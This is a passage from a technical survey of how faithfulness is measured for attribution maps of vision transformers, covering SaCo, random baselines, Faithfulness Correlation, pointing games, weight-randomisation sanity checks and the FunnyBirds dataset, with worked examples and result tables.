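3. Mask one group with the mean value of the image, leave everything else intact, and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Repeat this for each group, starting from the full image every time.
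4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score caused at least as large a drop, add the difference between the two scores to a running total. Otherwise subtract it.
5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

Writing s_i for the score of group i and d_i for the drop it causes, with the groups in descending order of score,

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

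The result lies between −1 and 1. For example, three groups might have scores of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Pair | Difference in score | Drops | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.5 and 0.1 | +3 |
| Groups 1 and 3 | 5 | 0.5 and 0.2 | +5 |
| Groups 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | −2 |

SaCo is (3 + 5 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. If the scores were 6, 3.5 and 0.5, the gap between groups 2 and 3 would be larger, so the same mistake would lower SaCo further, to 0.45.

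The formula uses only the order of the drops, not their sizes. Drops of 0.21, 0.19 and 0.20 would also give 0.6, although they are nearly equal and the scores are not. SaCo is therefore a weighted rank correlation. If every pair had equal weight, it would be Kendall's rank correlation, which inspired it. If the group scores are evenly spaced, it equals Spearman's.

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves SaCo unchanged. Wu and colleagues wanted this property because many programs rescale maps before display. Because of this property, SaCo also can't be used to check whether the scores add up to the logit.

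Other changes to the scores do affect SaCo, even when the ranking stays the same. For example, sharpening the map until the group scores were 36, 9 and 1 would raise SaCo to (27 + 35 − 8) / 70 = 0.77. So a method can raise its SaCo by concentrating its scores in the top group, provided that masking this group does the most damage.

### Random scores as a baseline

Random attribution gives every pixel a score drawn from a uniform distribution, without running the model. Any test of faithfulness should rank it below real methods. Its expected SaCo is zero, because the scores are as likely to order two pixel groups wrongly as correctly. The result varies widely from image to image, so only averages over many images are informative. Random scores produce almost evenly spaced groups, which makes SaCo close to Spearman's correlation, and for ten groups with unrelated rankings that correlation has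 a standard deviation of 0.33.

Wu and colleagues compared ten attribution methods with random attribution on three models (ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B) and three datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Besides SaCo, they used four older measures. Three of these mask the most relevant pixels first and record the accuracy, the drop in probability or the change in log-odds. The fourth masks the least relevant pixels first.

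On the older measures, random attribution did about as well as several advanced methods and beat some, including partial LRP, Transformer Attribution and AttCAT. On SaCo, it scored near zero on all three datasets, and most of the real methods scored higher.

One example in the paper is a photograph of a linnet, a small finch. Masking the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the ranking came from Transformer Attribution, raw attention or random scores. Masking more pixels changed little, so all three methods did well on the probability measure. When one group of pixels was masked at a time, the drops in confidence closely followed Transformer Attribution's scores. Several of raw attention's higher-scoring groups had almost no effect, and the random groups all had similar effects.

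Random attribution may do surprisingly well because of how its masked pixels are spread across the image. It scores each pixel separately, so masking the top-scoring 30% removes part of every patch. Transformer Attribution scores whole patches, so its masks leave many patches intact. Naseer and colleagues found that ViTs are robust to missing patches, but the models may cope less well when every patch is missing some pixels.

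The results for Integrated Gradients, which also scores single pixels, fit this explanation. The method did best on the three measures that mask the most relevant pixels first but worst on the one that masks the least relevant first. Scattered masks would damage the prediction in either order. However, Wu and colleagues did not try random scores for whole patches, so they did not test this explanation.

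Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, also found that masking tests often fail to separate random maps from real ones. They rescaled each test's results from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between random pixel selection and the average of the real methods. On ViT-B/16, the distance was 0.19 when they deleted pixels and 0.54 when they replaced them with the mean of each colour channel. On three convolutional networks, the mean fill gave only 0.07 to 0.22. The failure therefore depends on the fill and the model. Because the distance is absolute, it alone doesn't show whether the random map did better or worse than the real ones.

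Cohen and colleagues also suspect that scattered maps score better because of the damage their masks do to the image. On convolutional networks, the usual tests ranked SmoothGrad first, and its maps are scattered. Their own test uses an image generator to repaint the highest-scoring patches to look like the model's second-choice class, then checks whether the prediction changes to that class. Grad-CAM or another method with less scattered maps ranked first on this test. On the ViT, the test separated random from real maps about as well as the mean fill did (0.57).

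Random scores can do poorly on masking tests. Yoshikawa and colleagues tested explanations of their modified ViTs on ten datasets with four measures, and random attribution came last in all 40 comparisons. But Shapley estimates computed for a different model also beat random attribution every time. A map can therefore beat this baseline by marking regions that matter to most classifiers, even if it misses what is particular to the model being explained.

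### How ten methods scored

The table gives SaCo on ImageNet, averaged over the three ViTs, for three numbers of groups.

| Method (higher is better) | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| AttCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
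| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

GAE ranks first at every K. Its lead over Transformer Attribution is new, since the 2021 deletion tests showed almost no difference between them. The two methods differ only in that Transformer Attribution uses LRP relevance, so the relevance must make the map worse on this test. But Partial LRP beats raw attention, and both use the last attention map without gradients, so relevance seems to help only when gradients are missing.

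Most scores fall as the groups get smaller. Between K = 5 and K = 20, GAE's score drops by 40% and Transformer Attribution's by almost half. Wu and colleagues call the general decline slight, which understates the drop for these two methods. At K = 20, AttCAT has nearly caught up with GAE and scores well above Transformer Attribution. These methods are better at separating the object from the background than at ranking small regions, and a SaCo score means little without knowing K.

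AttCAT's third place also conflicts with the TokenTM experiments, where its ranking on DeiT was nearly useless. Grad-CAM's low score may again depend on the choice of layer, because Wu and colleagues followed the 2021 implementation.

To see which parts of a method matter, they compared four ways of using attention at K = 10.

| Uses all layers | Uses gradients | SaCo |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.184 |
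| Yes | No | 0.245 |
| No | Yes | 0.378 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.456 |

The first two rows are raw attention and rollout, and the last is GAE. Adding gradients roughly doubles the score, raising it by 0.19 with one layer and 0.21 with all layers. Using all the layers instead of one adds only 0.06 to 0.08. The deletion tests also found that gradients matter more than using all the layers, but the gap between rollout and GAE is much wider here, with GAE scoring 86% higher.

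Part of that gap could come from the distribution of the scores. GAE's clipping and its gradients may concentrate the map, and the example with squared scores shows that concentration alone can raise SaCo. Wu and colleagues did not run an experiment that would measure this effect by giving every map the same distribution of scores while keeping its ranking.

### SaCo still masks the image

With ten groups, SaCo never hides more than a tenth of the image at once, which is an advantage over deletion tests. Even with five groups (K = 5), it hides only a fifth, less than the quarter of missing patches at which Covert and colleagues saw a ViT's predictions drift.

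The value that replaces masked pixels can still affect the result, as Picard and colleagues found for deletion tests. Wu and colleagues used only the mean value of each image. Masking barely changes a group of pixels that is already close to that colour, however much the model relied on those pixels.

Masking groups separately can also miss the effect of redundant features, a problem that deletion tests partly avoid. Suppose the model needs only one of a dog's two ears, and a map correctly gives the ears scores of 5 and 4 and the background 1. If each ear is its own group, masking either one changes nothing. If masking the background then lowers the confidence by just 0.01, SaCo is (1 − 4 − 3) / 8 = −0.75. A deletion test would eventually mask both ears and measure the drop in confidence.

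Wu and colleagues support SaCo partly by showing that its rankings of individual samples have correlations of only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of older measures, which have an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. They conclude that SaCo captures an aspect of faithfulness that the others miss. The low correlations show that SaCo is different, but they don't show that it is right. Three of the older measures mask the same pixels in the same order, so their rankings are bound to be similar, and a measure that varies as much between images as SaCo does would have low correlations with any other measure.

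### Why conserving methods score near zero

LRP and conservative LRP (Ali and colleagues' method, which uses fixed-attention and LayerNorm rules) did hardly better than random scores. Mehri and colleagues call completeness, which is closely related to conservation, critical to faithfulness, so one would expect methods that conserve relevance to do well.

The result for LRP matches the 2021 deletion tests, where its ranking was also nearly random. The result for Conservative LRP is puzzling, because its attention rule did nearly as well as GAE on ViT-B in the masking test by Achtibat and colleagues, even without the γ-rule.

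Conservation itself can't be responsible, because SaCo ignores the total of the scores. Wu and colleagues don't explain the low scores, so the three possible causes that follow are conjecture.

The first is the sign of the scores. Conservative LRP gives negative relevance to evidence against the class, and SaCo is higher when masking such pixels does the least damage. But in a noisy map, large positive and large negative scores can lie side by side on the object. Suppose three groups of pixels have scores of 5, 0 and −5, with the first and last on the dog and the middle one in the background. If masking them causes drops of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.38, SaCo is 0.5. If the first and last drops are swapped, SaCo is −0.5. Over many images the average would be close to zero, even though the scores largest in magnitude are always on the dog. Ignoring the signs would rank the background last and give a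 SaCo of about 1.

Pixel-level noise could have a similar effect. Both Achtibat and colleagues and Nishankar and colleagues report that the plain rule makes pixel maps noisy. If the scores within each patch are mostly noise, every group consists of pixels scattered across the image. Masking any group then causes about the same drop, and chance determines the order of the drops.

The result for Integrated Gradients is evidence that neither explanation is complete. This method also produces signed scores for single pixels and noisy maps on ViTs, yet it scored 0.165, ten times as much as conservative LRP.

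The remaining possible explanation is that the implementations differed. If Wu and colleagues used the early code for this method, which lacked a rule for GELU, every MLP would have distorted the relevance passing back through it. Achtibat and colleagues may have used a more complete set of rules, which would explain their better result.

Three reruns of SaCo would help to decide between these causes: one using the absolute values of the scores, one using scores summed within each patch, and one adding the missing rule for GELU. The near-zero SaCo scores shouldn't be generalized to all of LRP, because the ten methods tested did not include AttnLRP or any version with the γ-rule.

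### Faithfulness Correlation

Faithfulness Correlation takes random sets of pixels, so the map does not determine what the test masks. For each set S it compares the total score of the pixels with the change in the output f when they are masked:

$$\text{FC} = \operatorname{corr}_S\!\left(\sum_{i \in S} R_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } S})\right).$$

Unlike SaCo, it uses the size of each effect. If the pixels contributed independently and the scores were exact, the correlation would be 1.

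In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues found that this measure did not distinguish between methods. Across 118 combinations of model and method, the averages ranged from −0.072 to +0.085, while the standard deviation across individual images was typically 0.23. They attribute this to the robustness of modern ViTs, whose output hardly changes when an important region is removed.

The settings are a more likely cause. The sets in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues held only about one pixel per patch on average, so the test never removed a region. Such random sets also tend to have similar total scores, because high and low pixel scores average out. The measure failed just as badly on ResNet-50, where the averages lay between −0.024 and +0.054, although convolutional networks are far less robust to masking.

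"Indistinguishable from noise" is also slightly too strong, because the HiLRP paper compares averages over many images with the spread of single images, and an average is much more precise than one image. Even with 100 images, the standard error of the average would be only about 0.023, so the highest value, 0.085, is probably not pure chance. Still, no method did consistently better than the others. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these benchmark settings and say that other set sizes and more trials could change it.

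Other work on ViTs has reported much higher values. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (2026) modifies GAE with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each token's state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method estimates how much a patch's features support the class and strengthens or weakens the attention to that patch accordingly. These are its results on validation images.

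| Images | Faithfulness Correlation | SaCo |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Endoscopy | 0.53 | 0.51 |

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) reports that the method improved on GAE by 9.7% to 43.0% in Faithfulness Correlation and by 10.5% to 34.8% in SaCo. Gains of that size imply that GAE's correlations were also well above zero. So the measure can give clear results on a ViT, and values from papers with different settings can't be compared.

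The same work also shows that SaCo can rise while a deletion test gets worse. A setting called the gate base controls how strongly the method alters the attention. Raising it from 2 to 20 on ImageNet increased SaCo from 0.340 to 0.426 and Faithfulness Correlation from 0.321 to 0.360. But the result of pixel flipping, a deletion test in which lower is better, worsened from 8.15 to 8.52. Stronger gating spreads the scores further apart, which may be why it raises the two measures that use the size of the scores.

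A high Faithfulness Correlation doesn't guarantee a useful map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which calls this measure μFidelity, compared it with the practical usefulness of attribution methods. μFidelity predicted usefulness no better than deletion did, and both predicted it poorly. This doesn't make the measure wrong, because usefulness is a different property from faithfulness.

### Agreement with Shapley values

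Instead of using Faithfulness Correlation, Nishankar and colleagues judged HiLRP by conservation and by its agreement with Shapley values. They divided each of 50 images into segments and estimated each segment's Shapley value by adding the segments in 64 random orders. The table gives Spearman's correlation between these values and each method's scores.

| Method (higher is better) | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
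|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

The 95% intervals are about ±0.06, so HiLRP and Grad-CAM are indistinguishable on Swin. Nishankar and colleagues treat the difference between the two methods on PVT as noise too. HiLRP is clearly ahead of Grad-CAM only on EfficientViT, where Grad-CAM also failed to locate objects. HiLRP's lead over SmoothGrad on EfficientViT is less certain because their intervals overlap.

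A correlation of about 0.5 is moderate, but the true agreement may be higher because the Shapley estimates use only 64 orders per image. The resulting sampling error usually lowers the correlation for every method.

Shapley values account for redundant evidence, such as the two ears, but they also depend on how removed segments are filled in. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so the comparison does not check whether a segment with 30% of the relevance contributed 30% of the score.

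HiLRP's results may also help explain conservative LRP's SaCo score, because both methods hold the attention weights constant. HiLRP agrees moderately well with Shapley values when compared over whole segments, where pixel noise can cancel. This fits the idea that noise lowered conservative LRP's score, but HiLRP also uses the γ-rule, and the three models here are not plain ViTs.

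## Tests of whether the map follows the class, the object and the learned weights

A map can do well on a masking test and still be nearly the same for every class, or for every network with the same architecture. Researchers check for these faults by changing the class, the weights or the contents of the picture and seeing whether the map changes as it should. They also compare maps with outlines of objects, a popular test that mostly measures plausibility.

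### Changing the class

Chefer and colleagues made a separate map for each class in photographs that contain objects of two classes. Transformer Attribution marked a different object for each class. Grad-CAM's maps also changed with the class, but Chefer and colleagues called them unconvincing. The other methods gave similar maps for both classes. Because a few pictures can't show how often a method succeeds, they also ran the deletion test on ImageNet, once with maps for the predicted class and once with maps for the true class.

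| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better): predicted class | True class | Least relevant first (higher is better): predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 16.04 | 54.16 | 55.04 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 19.64 | 50.49 | 50.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 33.56 | 41.52 | 42.02 |
| Full LRP | 41.94 | 41.93 | 43.49 | 43.49 |

The predicted-class and true-class maps for an image differ only if the model misclassifies it, so every difference in the table comes from misclassified images. Suppose a picture labelled "dog" also shows a cat, and the model answers "cat". Masking the areas that score highest in the "cat" map hides the cat, so the model may switch to the right answer, which raises its accuracy. Doing the same with the "dog" map hides the dog, and the model stays wrong. A class-specific method should therefore score better with the true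 class, as Transformer Attribution does.

If the model misclassifies a fifth of the images, a drop of 0.99 points overall means a drop of about five points on those images. This drop is evidence that the maps respond to the class, but the test is weak. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues observe that a misclassification in their ImageNet pictures almost always confuses two classes for which the same object is evidence. If a model mistakes a husky for a malamute, the maps for both breeds should lie on the same dog, so even a perfect method would gain little. Grad-CAM also improved by half a point on both tests, so a gain of this size doesn't show that a method's maps are good.

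### Several objects in one picture

*How to Probe* (2025) describes a stronger test, the Grid Pointing Game. Researchers join four ImageNet pictures of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, compute a map for each class, and measure the share of the map's positive relevance that falls in that class's quarter.

A method that ignores the class can't do well on this test. It gives the same map for all four classes, and the map's shares in the four quarters add up to one, so its average score is exactly 0.25, even if the map outlines all four objects perfectly. The target-class deletion test has no such fixed score for methods that ignore the class.

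*How to Probe* applied the 2021 method and rollout to ViTs, but used the grid to compare models trained in different ways, not to rank explanation methods. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) object in *FunnyBirds* that grids, like masked images, can take the model outside its training distribution.

Ordinary photographs with several labelled objects avoid this problem. The Energy Pointing Game measures the share of positive relevance inside the bounding box of each class in the picture. But its scores are harder to interpret, because boxes differ in size and can overlap. A map that ignores the class may score well on a large object and badly on a small one, so it has no single expected score.

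### Overlap with the object

Chefer and colleagues also compared their maps with hand-drawn outlines from ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 images in 445 categories. They measured pixel accuracy, mean overlap and average precision. For pixel accuracy, they marked every pixel that scored above the map's mean and counted how many pixels agreed with the outline. Mean overlap is the area shared by the marked region and the outline, divided by the total area they cover. Average precision uses the scores themselves, so it needs no cut-off.

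| Method (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy | Average precision | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| Full LRP | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |

Transformer Attribution leads rollout by more than six points on the two measures that use the map's mean as a cut-off, but by only 1.3 points on average precision. Much of its lead therefore seems to depend on where that mean falls. Full LRP did about as well as chance. If an object fills half the picture, marking a random half of the pixels gives an expected pixel accuracy of 50% and an overlap of about 33%.

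Partial LRP ranks second on overlap even though its maps hardly change with the class, so any method that finds the main object can score well on this test too.

More fundamentally, the person who drew the outline didn't know what the model uses. If a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them, a faithful map will overlap little with the boat's outline. A program that segments boats without running the network would still score high. Overlap is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if we already know that the model relies on the whole object. *Sparks of Explainability* accordingly treats agreement with human annotations as a measure of plausibility.

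### The Pointing Game and the centre of the picture

The Pointing Game checks only whether a map's highest point lies on the object. The benchmark of thirteen methods used bounding boxes for this check. In the version that *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes, each method receives the true label, and its score is the share of hits. According to the paper, this measures only precision. The paper's own variant uses the model's top five predictions and lets a method reject a class if its map's highest value is below a threshold.

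Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a method can score well without using the image's content. Nishankar and colleagues tested this with the same centred Gaussian blob for every image. It reached the maximum Pointing Game score on their ImageNet images. It also beat every attribution method they tested on average precision and overlap, two of the measures that Chefer and colleagues had used. However, Nishankar and colleagues used a different selection of images and computed these measures against bounding boxes, which favour a blob more than exact outlines do. The 2021 ranking may therefore still hold, but without a score for the blob on ImageNet-Segmentation, it is unclear how good a score of 61.95 is.

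The blob has a precedent in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* (2018), which included the image centre as a baseline on 4,952 photographs from the VOC dataset. A harder version of the pointing game, described in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), keeps only pictures in which the object fills less than a quarter of the image and another class is present as a distractor. The centre is a much worse guess in these pictures.

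Nishankar and colleagues found that only one localisation measure still separated the methods. It compares the share of relevance inside the object with the share of the image that the object covers. If an object covers 59% of the image and receives 70% of the relevance, the map is only 11 points better than a uniform one.

Unsigned methods have a different difficulty with images that contain several objects. *Sparks of Explainability* tested a method that scores a region by how much the output varies when the region is masked. On VOC and COCO, masking another object sometimes changed a class's score more than masking the object of that class. The paper's remedy was a signed version of the score.

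### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which can outline a bird without running any network. They proposed two tests to catch methods that behave like edge detectors.

- For the parameter test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared each new map with the original. If a method depends on what the network has learned, its map should change greatly.
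- For the data test, they shuffled the training labels and trained the same architecture until it fitted more than 95% of them. On new images this network only guesses, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on real labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the tests on convolutional and simpler networks. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights.

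Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the maps remained similar to the originals, and a viewer could still make out the bird after they had randomized the weights of several blocks. The rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map regardless of what the network computes.

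LRP carried back to the pixels ends with the same multiplication, so its signed maps are the ones to compare. Sixt and Landgraf argue that rules that keep only positive contributions give nearly the same map for every class. By the same argument, randomising the top layers would barely change the map, since the lower layers determine it. For GAE, randomising the classifier's weights would change the gradients but not the attention weights. If the attention weights dominate the map, it could look much the same afterwards.

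Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map may highlight the digit both for a trained network and for a random one that responds to any ink. The two maps would then be similar even if the method were perfect. In their causal terms, the task influences both the trained model and the test images, and one should average over tasks:

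$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x) .$$

Here S is the saliency map, M_t a network trained on task t, M′ a random network, and Λ the effect of the choice of network on the map for image x.

They designed tasks in which the right map differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, a network was trained to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image held a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle, and one network was trained to classify the digit and another the shape. They also placed pairs of small ImageNet pictures side by side and trained a network to classify only the object from one group of classes, such as an espresso but not the baboon beside it. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave different maps for trained and random networks, and the maps for trained networks marked the relevant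 object.

The evidence consists of example maps and doesn't overturn the original finding on ordinary images. It does show that Guided Backpropagation depends on the model, contrary to the stronger conclusion people drew. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but consider the test too weak for choosing between methods. Even a program that draws new random scores on every run would pass easily, because its map changes whether or not the weights do.

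There are few results for relevance propagation on ViTs. The 2021 paper did not include a randomisation test. Nishankar and colleagues report that HiLRP passes one, and conclude that its maps depend on the learned weights and not just on the architecture.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, ran the parameter test on HiT, a transformer they designed to be interpretable. Patch tokens in HiT never attend to one another, and only attention updates the class token, so the final class token is a sum of contributions from the patches. After randomisation, HiT's maps correlated below 0.5 with the originals, ignoring signs. Randomising the classifier layer alone caused the largest change. But HiT's maps are taken directly from this sum, so the result doesn't apply to Transformer Attribution or GAE on an ordinary ViT.

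### Checking the sign of the top score

If a map gives a region a high positive score, removing that region should make the model less confident. Liu and colleagues turned this into the faithfulness violation test. For each input, they find the feature x* with the largest score in absolute value, remove it, and record the change in the confidence of the predicted class ŷ:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}} .$$

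The map violates faithfulness on an input if its score for the top region, x*, and ΔC have opposite signs. Suppose x* has a positive score, and removing it raises the model's confidence in "donut" from 0.6 to 0.7. Then ΔC is −0.1, and the input counts as a violation.

The transformers that Liu and colleagues tested were VisualBERT and LXMERT, the two question-answering models from the GAE paper. They removed features by dropping the token, blocking attention to it, or replacing it with a mask token (a vector of zeros for an image region), and averaged the results across the three methods.

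| Method | Share of inputs with a violation (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GAE | 0.212 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.265 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 0.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.419 |
| Rollout | 0.434 |
| Raw attention | 0.454 |
| Partial LRP | 0.461 |
| Random scores | 0.468 |
| Gradient × input | 0.501 |

For raw attention, rollout and partial LRP, the top feature was evidence against the answer nearly as often as a random feature would be. GAE and Transformer Attribution did far better, but even GAE's top feature was evidence against the answer in about one case in five. GAE may do better than Transformer Attribution because it uses attention weights, which are never negative and so can't turn a negative gradient into evidence for the answer.

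Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the sign of the gradient, but their ablation suggests that its size matters about as much. On one set of questions, multiplying attention by the full gradient lowered the violation rate from 0.40 to 0.06. Using only the gradient's sign lowered it to 0.27, and using only its absolute value, to 0.25. The absolute value doesn't distinguish support from opposition, so it must help by changing which feature ranks highest.

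Masking tests can miss these errors because they mask a large part of the input, which can hide a mistake about the single highest-scoring feature. When Liu and colleagues masked features in order and measured performance, raw attention beat last-layer attention × gradient (0.477 against 0.538, where lower is better), even though raw attention had many more violations.

The violation test has the opposite limitation, since it examines only one feature per input. It also can't measure what GAE and Transformer Attribution lose by clipping negative scores, whereas a signed method such as BiCAM risks a violation whenever its strongest score is negative. On a plain ViT, the test would need regions larger than single patches. An image region in VisualBERT or LXMERT is a whole detected object, but removing one of a ViT's 196 patches hardly changes its output, so the sign of ΔC would often be noise.

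### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds is a dataset of computer-generated bird images in which researchers can remove one body part without changing anything else. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and each of the 50 species has a different combination of part designs. Hesse and colleagues rendered 50,000 training and 500 test images, with random objects in the background and varied lighting and viewpoints.

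To measure a part's importance, they render the same scene without it and record how far the model's logit falls. This is a leave-one-out test, but the altered image looks natural because no grey patch covers the missing part. They also removed random parts from half of the training images, so the model is familiar with birds that lack a beak, for example. Most objections to masking tests therefore don't apply here.

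One measure compares each part's total score with the effect of removing that part. It equals (1 + r)/2, where r is the average rank correlation, so 0.5 means no correlation. Target sensitivity tests whether the map follows the class. It uses two species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture. If the first shares its beak and wings and the second shares its feet and tail, then the beak and wings should score higher in the first species' map, and the feet and tail should score higher in the second's. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for ViT-B/16 (higher is better).

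| Method | Answer stays with only the important parts | Answer changes without them | Ranking of parts | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| RISE | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Rollout | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
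| LIME | 0.96 | 0.96 | – | – |

Transformer Attribution's score of 0.95 is the best evidence that its maps follow the class. Grad-CAM's maps changed between classes in the 2021 pictures, but in this test they changed in the right direction no more often than expected by chance. Integrated Gradients' score fell from 0.91 to 0.74 when Hesse and colleagues used absolute values, so evidence against a class helps to tell classes apart.

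The high target-sensitivity score is compatible with the experiment by Jo and colleagues, in which Transformer Attribution ranked the patches almost identically for the two most likely classes. Target sensitivity measures only whether a part's score is higher in one map than in the other, so a tiny difference is enough. Hesse and colleagues also chose species whose evidence lies on different parts of the bird, and kept only images on which the model treated those parts differently, whereas rival ImageNet classes often share their evidence.

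Transformer Attribution did less well at ranking the parts. Its score of 0.74 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.48, and rollout, which doesn't use the class, scored slightly higher. That gap is too small to be meaningful, since Integrated Gradients' score on this measure changed by 0.03 when Hesse and colleagues trained the ViT a second time. They report that all the methods they examined are weak at estimating the relative importance of parts.

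The answers are known only in a limited sense, because removing one part at a time assumes that the parts act separately, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the real model may not work that way. The trained ViT also ignored the background objects completely, so the dataset can't show whether a map would reveal a model's reliance on the background. Overlap with the object is most misleading as a measure when a model does rely on the background.

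HiT provides another kind of known answer to check maps against, because its logit is an exact sum of patch contributions. On ImageNet, Jeanneret and colleagues restored patches to a blank image in order of importance and measured the area under the probability curve. HiT's own contributions scored 0.57, Grad-CAM applied to HiT scored 0.49 and an adapted rollout scored 0.40. The sum treats the attention weights as fixed, much like the fixed-attention rule, so it leaves out any effect a patch has by directing attention elsewhere.
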